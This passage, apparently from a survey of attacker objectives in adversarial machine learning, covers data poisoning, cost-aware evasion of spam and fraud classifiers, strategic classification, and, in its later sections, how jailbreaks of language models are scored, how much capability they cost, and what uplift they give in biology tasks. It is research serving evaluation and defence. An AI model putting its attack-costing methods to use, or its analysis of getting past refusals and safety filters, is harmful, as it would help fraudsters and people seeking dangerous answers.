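$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x;\, \theta_c - \eta\, g) = t\}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_c; x, t)$$

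They expect a larger $\delta$ to mean a harder attack. They also apply Lu and colleagues' minimum budget to the model at the end of this step.

A simpler predictor of attack success is how often clean networks classify the image correctly during training. Success averaged 93.83% for the images they got right least often, and fell as low as 47.28% for some target labels on the images they got right most often. This seems to conflict with Rose and colleagues' finding that clean accuracy and loss do not predict a group's difficulty, but the settings are very different. A deep network can often change its prediction for one image without affecting many others, which a linear model is much less able to do. How consistently a deep network classifies an image may therefore matter more than what surrounds that image.

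All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Without the data, the attacker cannot calculate the exact clean model, the loss difference for each group or the best next poisoned example. Xu and colleagues note that instance-targeted attacks become much less effective when the attacker has to use a substitute model.

The target-model attacks on linear models also let the attacker give poisoned examples any valid features and any label. A real attacker may have less choice, but a more limited attack sometimes does almost as well. Random label flipping cut an SVM's accuracy on one group in the Adult dataset to 2.8%, while the target-model attack reached 0% with the same number of poisoned examples.

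### Choosing the group

An attacker who can choose the group as well as the error rate should solve

$$\max_{G,\; r} \;\; V(G, r) - c\; n(G, r)$$

where $V(G, r)$ is the value of misclassifying a share $r$ of group $G$, $n(G, r)$ is the number of poisoned examples this takes, and $c$ is the cost of each one. The target model belongs inside $n$, because a bad target can make an attractive group look unprofitable. In the two-feature example, if the attack is worth \$1,000 and each poisoned example costs \$2, the first target yields a profit of \$826 and the second a loss of \$294.

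The two groups of clerical workers show how value and difficulty trade off. At \$2 per example, attacking the women listed as unmarried costs \$628 and attacking those listed as "not in family" costs \$2,196. The second group is the better choice only if it is worth at least \$1,568 more to the attacker. An attacker who can add no more than 1,000 examples cannot attack the second group, whatever its value, because that attack needs 1,098.

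Group size could affect this choice more than it affects difficulty. Rose and colleagues found no strong correlation between a group's size and the number of examples needed to attack it. If the attacker earns a fixed amount per misclassified person, a group of 300 is worth three times as much as a group of 100 that takes the same number of examples to attack. An attacker who wants to harm one small community does not benefit from choosing a larger group.

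Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by their success on the hardest targets. That standard suits an attacker who cannot choose the target, such as someone with a grudge against one person. An attacker with several equally valuable targets needs only one of them to be easy. With three random pairs of airplane photograph and wrong label from Xu and colleagues' test, the chance that at least one pair succeeded in every trial would be about $1 - 0.4133^3$, or 93%.

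## Gain minus cost: attackers who want a profit

An evasion attacker can also weigh an attack's gain against its cost for each input. Researchers included this trade-off in the attack objective long before most of them started working on images.

### A spammer with a utility function

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters malicious inputs. In their experiments, the adversary maximises the average over spam messages of

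$$g \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(x_a) = \text{legitimate}] \;-\; c(x, x_a)$$

Here $g$ is the gain from getting a message through, and $c$ is the total cost of the individual changes. For each message, the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets it through and makes them only if they cost less than $g$.

Their target was naive Bayes, a filter that adds up the evidence from each word. Each change to an email has a cost and lowers the spam score by some amount, and the spammer has to get the score below the threshold at the lowest total cost. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast solution in general. With rounded scores, though, the attack took at most about half a second per email.

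Dalvi and colleagues set the gain at 20 per message and tried three cost functions on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. Adding a word cost 1 in the first, adding a character cost 0.1 in the second, and replacing a word with a synonym cost 1 in the third. The researchers also built a filter that anticipates the attack.

| Spammer's options | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
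|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter does well partly because it is given the spammer's exact gain, costs and strategy, and the spammer knows everything about the ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues concede that neither side is likely to have such complete information in practice, but think each could make a rough guess.

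### Finding the cheapest disguise by trial

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. The aim is to find an input that gets through at the lowest cost, where the cost is

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\, |x_i - x_i^*|$$

The spammer would most like to send the message $x^*$, and changing feature $i$ by one unit costs $a_i$. Deleting the product's name, for instance, should cost more than deleting most other words.

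This objective has no gain term, so an attacker who follows it never gives up, however high the cost. Lowd and Meek tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, counting each word added or obfuscated as a cost of 1. The median message needed 23 changes to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past the other filter, a maximum entropy model. The highest number of changes was 723. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model, who gains 20 per message, would have abandoned that message.

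More than half of the attacks found a disguise whose cost was within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%, although the theory guarantees only a cost of at most double the minimum. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first useful change, which were 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for the maximum entropy model.

Lowd and Meek also showed that when the classifier is linear and features can take any value, the cheapest attack changes only the feature that moves the score furthest per dollar. Suppose the score has to fall by 6 points. Feature A lowers it by 3 points per unit and costs \$1 per unit, while feature B lowers it by 2 points per unit and costs \$0.50. Changing B alone takes 3 units and costs \$1.50. An attacker who instead wants to keep the largest change to any one feature as small as possible moves both features by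 1.2 units and pays \$1.80.

### Why images lost their price list

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, say that researchers largely abandoned costs in favor of distance limits after the discovery of adversarial examples in image models. Researchers wanted the altered image to look the same to a person and keep its true label, and a small distance was a convenient way to approximate both. Pixel values are also all the same kind of quantity, and changing them costs no money.

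The two approaches overlap, because Lowd and Meek's cost is a weighted distance. With a weight of 1 per word, it counts the changed words. But the weights in a cost describe what the attacker gives up, while a distance limit describes how different the input may look.

A distance limit can be meaningless for tabular data. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that uses the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether changing the amount from \$200 to \$201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, but the fraudster knows what each change costs.

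### A budget and a margin

Kireev and colleagues define two attackers. The cost-bounded adversary accepts any successful disguise that costs no more than a fixed budget $B$:

$$\max_{x_a \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x_a) \neq y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x_a) \le B$$

The cost function can take almost any form, as long as it is zero for an unchanged input and positive for any other. It can handle categorical as well as numerical features, and it can be higher for raising a value than for lowering it.

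The second attacker also looks at the gain $g(x_a)$ from a successful attack. *Utility* is gain minus cost, and the utility-bounded adversary attacks only if it reaches a margin $\tau$:

$$\max_{x_a \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x_a) \neq y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_a) - c(x, x_a) \ge \tau$$

If the disguise doesn't affect the gain, then $g(x_a) = g(x)$ and the condition becomes

$$c(x, x_a) \;\le\; g(x) - \tau \;=\; B(x)$$

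The attacker therefore has a separate budget for each input. With a margin of \$50, a \$200 payment has a budget of \$150 and a \$2,000 payment has a budget of \$1,950. When every input is worth the same, all the budgets are equal and the two objectives coincide, as they did for Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, who could profitably add up to about 20 words to any message.

The margin $\tau$ only sets a minimum profit, so the objective treats all attacks that meet it as equally good. With $\tau = 0$, for example, a disguise for the \$2,000 payment that costs \$250 is rated no better than one that costs \$1,900, although the first earns \$1,750 and the second \$100. A higher margin can also make the attacker refuse profitable attacks, which is sensible only if each attack has costs missing from $c$, such as the fraudster's time.

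In an appendix, Kireev and colleagues give an objective that does maximise profit:

$$\max_{x_a \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x_a) \neq y]\,\big[g(x_a) - c(x, x_a)\big]_+ \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x_a) \le B$$

The symbol $[\cdot]_+$ replaces losses with zero. This attacker chooses the most profitable disguise but still has the same budget for every input. In preliminary experiments, the results differed only marginally from those of the cost-bounded attack. If the gain is fixed, the most profitable disguise is the one with the lowest cost, and the search method usually finds something close to it anyway.

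### Two payments

A fraudster has two payments to get past a bank's classifier, one worth \$200 and one worth \$2,000. Each costs \$250 to disguise. An attacker with a budget of \$300 per payment attacks both, while an attacker who wants a profit attacks only the second. The table also shows what happens if disguising the second payment costs \$1,000.

| Cost of disguising the \$2,000 payment | Attacker | Payments attacked | Net result |
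|---|---|---|---|
| \$250 | \$300 budget | Both | −\$50 + \$1,750 = \$1,700 |
| \$250 | Profit-seeker | \$2,000 only | \$1,750 |
| \$1,000 | \$300 budget | \$200 only | −\$50 |
| \$1,000 | Profit-seeker | \$2,000 only | \$1,000 |

In the last two rows, each attacker gets one of two payments past the classifier, so their success rates are equal, but one loses \$50 and the other makes \$1,000.

A larger budget would not solve the problem, because any budget that allows the \$1,000 disguise also allows the \$250 one. With \$1,000 per payment, the first attacker can afford to disguise the valuable payment but still spends \$250 to disguise the \$200 one, and nets \$950.

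In the earlier example of a hundred payments, the attack costs were equal, so only the gains mattered. When costs vary too, the attacker has to compare the gain with the cost for each payment.

### What the greedy search earned

The attack by Kireev and colleagues treats every possible version of an input as a point on a map, with a path between any two versions that differ in one feature. At each step, it compares the available changes by

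$$\frac{\text{increase in the model's score for the wanted label}}{\text{cost of the change}}$$

The method makes the change with the highest ratio and repeats until the label flips or no change within the budget is left. The attacker must be able to query the model for its scores but doesn't need its gradients, so the method also works on decision trees.

They tested it on three datasets. One has 3,400 Twitter accounts, and the attacker wants bots to pass as humans and can buy likes, retweets and older accounts. Another has about 600,000 card payments from IEEE-CIS. The fraudster gains the amount of the payment and can change the device type for \$0.10, the email domain for \$0.20 and the card type for \$20, which is roughly what a card sells for on darknet markets.

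The third dataset contains 300,000 applications for home loans, and the gain is the size of the loan. Applying at a different hour costs \$0.10, and a fake diploma costs \$1,000. Each time an applicant pays \$10,000 to share a stranger's good credit, their credit score moves halfway to a perfect 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

The table shows success rates on the first two datasets, averaged over three types of model. "Break-even" means the attacker accepts any disguise that costs no more than the gain.

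| Data | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Break-even | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 45.3% (\$10) | 56.6% (\$30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Twitter bots | 80.2% (\$1,000) | 85.4% (\$10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

Kireev and colleagues found that most Twitter bots could pass as human for \$1,000, but only about a fifth were worth disguising. That fraction depends heavily on how they value an account. They measure the gain in followers and the cost in dollars, so subtracting the cost from the gain values each follower at \$1. If a follower were worth ten cents, even fewer bots would be worth disguising.

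For card payments, the break-even rule and the \$30 budget give almost the same success rate, because disguising a payment costs little compared with the value of most payments. The 68.2% figure for unlimited spending is doubtful, because changing all three features costs only \$20.30, so a \$30 budget already allows every attack that unlimited spending does. Wider versions of the same search, also with no spending limit, succeeded about 56% of the time.

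Kireev and colleagues also report the average utility per attack:

| Data | Cost-bounded attack | Utility-bounded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | about \$10 to \$125, depending on the model | up to about \$200 |
| Home loans | \$400,000 to \$600,000 | \$200,000 to \$400,000 |

The home-loan figures count the whole loan as profit, which makes sense for a fraudster who never intends to repay. An applicant who plans to repay gains far less from approval and might not pay \$10,000 to improve a credit score.

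It is also unclear what these averages include. Kireev and colleagues define average utility over successful attacks only, and a successful attack must earn at least the required margin. They tested margins of up to \$1,000 on payments and \$800,000 on loans. The reported averages are too low to cover only successful attacks at all of these margins, so they either count failed attacks as zero or leave out the higher margins.

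Average profit can rise while total profit falls. If four possible attacks would earn \$10, \$10, \$10 and \$100, attacking all of them earns \$130 in total and \$32.50 on average. If the attacker requires a margin of \$50, it makes only the \$100 attack, which raises the average to \$100 but cuts the total to \$100.

Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy search with a slower search that always finds the cheapest adversarial example. On the payment data, the greedy attack cost 1.03 times the optimum on average against TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Over all three models, the average was 1.80 times the optimum but the median was exactly the optimum, so most of the excess comes from a few expensive cases, some of which cost more than 100 times the optimum.

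A greedy search can select a needlessly expensive attack when cheap changes work only in combination. Suppose a new device and a new email domain cost \$0.30 together and get a payment approved, but neither has any effect alone. A new card also gets the payment approved, but costs \$20. Because neither cheap change helps by itself, the greedy search selects the card, which costs about 67 times as much.

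### Costs that nobody has to set by hand

Somebody has to research a price list like this for every new dataset. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) avoids that work by replacing prices with the size of each change and the number of features changed. Its attack limits the change in each ordered feature to a small share of that feature's range, one thirtieth in the main tests. It then tries to change as few features as possible by repeatedly freezing the one that contributes least to the attack.

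CaFA also learns from the data which combinations of values are plausible, and adjusts the altered input to fit. For example, a web page whose links are all empty cannot have 20% of its links pointing to other sites. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on phishing pages, bank marketing and census data. Its attacks both fooled the model and satisfied these rules more often than those of earlier methods.

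The substitutes are useful for comparing models across many datasets, but they can lead to the wrong attack for a profit-seeker. In the example above, changing the card alters one feature, while changing the device and email alters two. An attack that minimises the number of altered features therefore uses the \$20 disguise instead of the \$0.30 one. Limiting each feature's range doesn't prevent this, because all three features are unordered categories.

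Some current evaluations prioritize other concerns over cost. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes CaFA but uses two other attacks, CAA and CAPGD, because they subsumed the alternatives and came with curated datasets and constraints. Those are good reasons when testing what is possible, but they have little to do with which attacks would be profitable.

### When the disguise changes the gain

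The separate budget for each input depends on the gain staying fixed. Lowd and Meek mention a case where the gain changes. A card fraudster who gives up some purchases is less likely to get caught but also takes less money. Suppose the \$2,000 payment costs \$1,000 to disguise, but a \$1,400 payment would cost only \$100 to disguise. Lowering the amount raises the profit from \$1,000 to \$1,300, so the fraudster has to choose the amount and the disguise together.

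Kireev and colleagues tested this on undefended models by letting the fraudster change the payment amount, and found little difference in success or utility. But they set the attacker's cost at \$1 for every \$1 added to the payment, so a larger payment could not increase profit directly and could help only if the classifier was less likely to flag it. Someone using a stolen card may be able to raise the amount at no cost, and would then have a strong reason to do so.

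As in the general template, sales lost because of a disguise can either reduce the gain or count as a cost, and utility is the same either way. But the choice matters under a fixed budget, because lost sales don't use up cash. A spammer with \$300 to spend can afford a disguise that costs \$250 in cash and loses \$200 in sales, but including both amounts in $c$ would bring the cost to \$450 and rule it out.

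### Repeated attempts and shared costs

The attacker in Kireev and colleagues' framework tests disguises on the model for free and discards the ones that fail. Often the only available test is a real attempt that costs money. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds makes an average profit of

$$g - \frac{c}{q}$$

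If each attempt costs \$20 and has a 5% chance of success, the attacker spends an average of \$400 per success. The attacker would therefore lose \$200 on average when pursuing a \$200 payment and make \$1,600 when pursuing a \$2,000 payment.

Lowd and Meek's objective doesn't penalize queries, and their results show another trade-off, between the number of queries and the number of words changed. Against naive Bayes, an attacker with a list of 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries and changed 23 words. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker needed 25,000 queries but changed 34 words.

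Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the spammer can reuse the result. Suppose one query costs as much as the sales lost when one delivered message contains one extra changed word. The longer list then pays off after about 21,500 messages. A fraudster who needs only one payment approved would do better with the short list.

An attacker may also be able to reuse a disguise. A \$250 disguise loses money on one \$200 payment but earns \$1,750 if it works for ten. Dalvi and colleagues and Kireev and colleagues both count the disguise's cost separately for each input, which can make small frauds look less profitable than they are.

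Reuse also gives the defender time to respond. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, with a spammer who could only add words, the game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added words that the filter associated with legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter associated those words with spam, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter then associated them with legitimate mail again. When estimating the gain from a disguise, a spammer should therefore count only the messages it will get through before the next retraining.

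### People who adapt without being enemies

Parents who know that a school favours children from homes with many books can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a field with almost the same mathematics as Dalvi and colleagues' game. A decision-maker publishes a classifier $f$, and each person then picks the features $x_a$ that maximise

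$$f(x_a) - c(x, x_a)$$

Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by being accepted and changes their features only if the change costs less than 2.

Unlike an attacker who wants errors, a student gains from admission whether or not they deserve it, so every entry in the "accepted" column of a payoff matrix is positive. Hardt and colleagues reject zero-sum models because the student and the college both benefit when a good student gets into a good college. They also define gaming as behaviour that is neither dishonest nor against the rules.

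The two fields overlap, though. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network and set the cost of changing a message to roughly reflect the revenue the spammer would lose. Removing a link to malware was expensive because the spammer had sent the message to spread that link.

Kireev and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that work on strategic classification almost always limits gains to +1 and −1. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) allows any positive reward $\gamma$ in the standard model, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) has a general reward $r$ and a spending limit. But both models apply one reward to everyone, so they cannot represent a \$200 payment and a \$2,000 payment in the same dataset. Doubling the reward has the same effect on who adapts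 as halving all the costs.

Both papers also question whether people maximise reward minus cost. The 2021 paper cites evidence that people sometimes spend effort changing their features in the wrong direction, and the 2024 paper adds behavioural biases to the model. A professional fraudster who can test many variants probably comes closer to maximising reward minus cost than a loan applicant who applies once.

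People can also acquire the quality the classifier is meant to detect, which attackers usually cannot do. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) defines improvement as changing features that affect a person's true qualification, and gaming as changing features that don't. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), gaming has a lower cost than improvement but might fail, while improvement always works. If the cost of improvement is low enough, people begin to choose it before gaming becomes worthwhile. If it is very high, everyone who acts chooses gaming.

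Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, even approximating the decision-maker's best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even a locally optimal classifier is hard to compute.

### The risk of getting caught

Kireev and colleagues suggest including the risk of detection by subtracting its expected cost from the gain. If $p$ is the probability of getting caught and $L$ is the penalty, the expected profit is

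$$(1-p)\,g \;-\; pL \;-\; c$$

For the \$2,000 payment with a \$250 disguise, a 10% risk of losing the payment and owing a \$5,000 penalty cuts the expected profit from \$1,750 to \$1,050. The attack stops being profitable when the risk reaches 25%, or about 14% if the disguise costs \$1,000.

Detection risk is also the main reason for an attacker to keep changes small. A distance limit treats every change below some size as safe and every larger one as unacceptable. If the objective instead includes detection risk as a cost, the attacker can make a conspicuous change when the gain is large enough.

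Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add this risk to strategic classification. A lender audits each feature $j$ with its own detection probability $p_j$. Faking that feature then has an effective price of

$$\text{cost of faking} + p_j \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value between being accepted and being caught, or $g + L$ in the notation above.

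In their example, a rejected applicant can invent assets at a cost of 0.2, inflate their income for 0.3, or earn a real credential for 0.6. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so $\Delta$ is 2.

| Option | Price without audits | Price with 5% detection | Price with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

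If the chance of detection is 5%, the applicant invents assets, but at 40% the same applicant earns the credential. The switch happens at 20%, where both options cost the same.

In this model, the chance of detection depends on which features the applicant fakes, not on how far they change them. Faking both features, each with a 40% chance of detection, would raise the overall chance to $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, with linear costs, an applicant never needs to fake more than one feature. If the audit were better at detecting large changes, it could be worthwhile to make several small ones instead.

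Applicants respond only to the product $p_j \Delta$, so detecting 5% of fakes with $\Delta = 16$ deters the same people as detecting 40% with $\Delta = 2$. This holds for applicants who care only about the average outcome, such as a fraudster who spreads the risk over hundreds of payments. An applicant who could lose everything in a single audit may be more cautious than the formula predicts.

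## Language models: when success is not a label

A bank's classifier either approves a payment or blocks it. A language model writes free text, one word or word fragment (a *token*) at a time, so a request has countless possible replies. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is an attack that gets a model to answer such a request anyway.

In the general template, the payoff $u$ depends on the model's output and a true label $y$. A harmful request has no true label, and no single reply counts as the error. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, say that neither the correctness nor the usefulness of such a reply can be defined algorithmically. For example, if someone asks an assistant about their next meeting and it replies that the meeting comes after the current one, the reply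 is correct but useless. In their mathematics, they simply assume a function that returns "true" for acceptable results.

An experiment needs an actual function, so researchers use a judge $J$, which is either a person or a program:

$$\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\, J(q,\, f(a(q))) \,\big]$$

Here $q$ is the harmful request, $a(q)$ is the input the attacker sends instead, and $f$ is the model. The judge's score depends on the request and the reply, but not on what the attacker does with the reply. The score is therefore a proxy for the attacker's payoff, and an attack can score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

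### Four links between a reply and a gain

A reply helps the attacker only if the model doesn't refuse, the reply answers the question, the answer is correct, and the answer lets the attacker do something they could not otherwise do. The table shows how two invented attacks fare on each of these four conditions.

| Replies to 1,000 requests | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Not a refusal | 950 | 400 |
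| Answers the question | 500 | 380 |
| Answers it correctly | 100 | 350 |
| Enables something new | 40 | 10 |

A researcher who counts refusals, or replies that address the question, would rank A first. One who counts correct answers would rank B first by a wide margin. But nearly all of B's correct answers were already easy to find with a search engine, so counting only those that weren't puts A first again.

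### Why early success rates were too high

The simplest judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that judges like this explain why so many papers reported success rates near 100%. When they tried to reproduce one paper's 43% success rate against GPT-4, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

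Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model for three ratings and combines them:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The "refused" rating is 0 or 1, and the other two are on a five-point scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse, but gets 2 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing, scores $(0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375$, while the phrase-matching judge would give it 1.

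Souly and colleagues compared several judges with five human raters on 1,361 replies from four models and 17 jailbreaks. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the average human score, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

| Judge | Bias | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
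|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the reply refuses | 0.354 | 0.407 | −0.291 |
| OpenAI's content moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The two judges that check only for refusals overestimated success and tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. A researcher who used one of them to improve an attack could easily have made the attack less useful. The moderation tool underestimated success. It checks for harmful content but can miss a harmful answer written in neutral language.

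Souly and colleagues attribute the overestimates to jailbreaks' tendency to make models less capable. A judge that looks only for refusals gives the top score to a model that complies but can no longer answer the question. To test capability separately from willingness, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that already answers harmful requests, and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers. Optimising for an agreeable opening therefore may not produce a useful answer to a harmful request.

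The average score of a single jailbreak can also understate what a persistent attacker could get. No jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any of the three safety-trained models in the main test, but choosing the best of the 37 for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. This assumes that the attacker can recognise the best reply, as the benchmark's judge does, but someone who needs to ask the question may not be able to tell a good answer from a convincing bad one.

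### Newer judges still disagree

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran six judges on the same replies and compared their verdicts with human labels. Each judge defines success differently. JailbreakRadar, for example, can accept a reply that offers to help, provided it stays relevant and adds some substance of its own. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each one.

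One of the two datasets contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. People judged only 73 of these to be successful jailbreaks, so a judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would report a 100% success rate instead of 22%.

JailbreakBench, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that called every reply a failure would have agreed 78% of the time. Mu's percentages imply that JailbreakBench counted about 85 successes, of which 30 were false, and missed 18 real ones. Its overall success rate of 26% is close to the human figure only because the two kinds of error partly cancel. JADES, the most accurate judge in the comparison, had about 10 false successes and missed 6 real ones.

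JADES was also the most accurate on the other dataset, but its developers created that dataset, which may share the judge's assumptions about what success means. Five of the six judges used the same underlying language model, so the differences among those five come mainly from their instructions and procedures.

Mu counts partially successful replies as successes, and JADES counts a reply as successful if it scores only 0.25. If a request has four equally important parts and the reply answers two of them perfectly, it scores 0.5 and is a success under JADES. Half an answer may be useless to an attacker who needs all four parts, but nearly as useful as a complete answer to one who can look up the missing parts elsewhere.

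### How many of the answers are right

A judge may accept a wrong answer if it is specific and convincing, because checking it could take an expert or a laboratory. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or multiple-choice questions about biology, applied eight types of jailbreak, and checked the answers. Because they also had each model's accuracy before they made it refuse, they could measure the loss:

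$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy of jailbroken replies}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy covers only replies that are not refusals, so the tax is separate from the success rate.

Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of school mathematics problems right. The test then gave it a standing instruction not to answer mathematics questions, which the jailbreaks had to overcome. The most damaging jailbreak reduced its accuracy by 91% (the abstract gives 92%), to about 8 correct answers in every 100 replies, while some others caused almost no loss. Adding a second instruction that cancelled the first left accuracy unchanged, so the losses came from the other jailbreaks and not from the refusal instruction.

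Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax. Suppose one attack gets past the refusal 99% of the time with a 91% tax, and another gets past it 20% of the time with no tax. On the school problems, the first would yield 8 correct answers per 100 requests and the second would yield 19.

The second attack has another advantage, because wrong answers are often harder to recognize than refusals. If a correct answer is worth \$10 and acting on a wrong one costs \$2, the attacker loses about \$98 per 100 requests with the first attack and earns about \$185 with the second.

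The tax on multiple-choice questions needs to be read differently because a model can guess correctly. Llama originally got 79.2% of the four-option biology questions right. If a jailbreak removed all the model's knowledge, random guessing would still get 25% right, so the tax would be only 68%.

In the 2025 study, larger versions of Llama lost about as much accuracy to jailbreaks as smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable versions of Anthropic's Claude lost less. On average across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model they tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Losses were usually larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most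 reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least.

The two studies used different models, attacks and questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and question set. This is a reasonable model of a determined attacker, but the attacker would need some questions with known answers to choose the best method. They used harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and most of the jailbreaks in their set do not get past the filters that Anthropic currently runs alongside its models. The 7.7% loss therefore describes the quality of the answers an attacker gets, but not how often an attacker would get one.

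### What the person could not otherwise do

Even a correct answer adds nothing if the person could easily have found it elsewhere. The gain from using the model is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{person succeeds with the model}) - P(\text{person succeeds without it})$$

The benchmarks above don't measure the second probability. Souly and colleagues deliberately kept it high in StrongREJECT by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the replies would not create a new danger. A perfect score on that benchmark could therefore mean only that the attacker saved an hour of searching.

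Measuring the gain requires human participants, a real task and a control group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

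The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with language models (5.2%) did, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
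| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People with language models also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of that group reached it. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

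The value of this partial progress depends on the attacker's payoff. An attacker who has only eight weeks and gains nothing from an unfinished virus is no better off for reaching a later step. The same progress could be valuable to someone who can continue for a year or get help with the last step.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in completion to a roughly 2.6-fold increase.

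The trial also simplified the real problem. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or acquire materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block harmful exchanges. Someone using a jailbreak would have to get past those filters and might also get less accurate answers.

The models are now more than a year old. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill at using them are changing.

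The participants' inexperience may also explain some of the gap between the models' good benchmark scores and their small effect in the laboratory. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. An expert could notice more of them but would also have been more likely to succeed without the model, so the gain for experts could be higher or lower. This trial cannot show which.

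### Agents: the attacker wants an action

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out its output, for instance by running code or sending an email. Attackers who target agents often want a particular action, and a program can check whether it happened:

$$u = \mathbf{1}[\text{the system ends in a state the attacker wants}]$$

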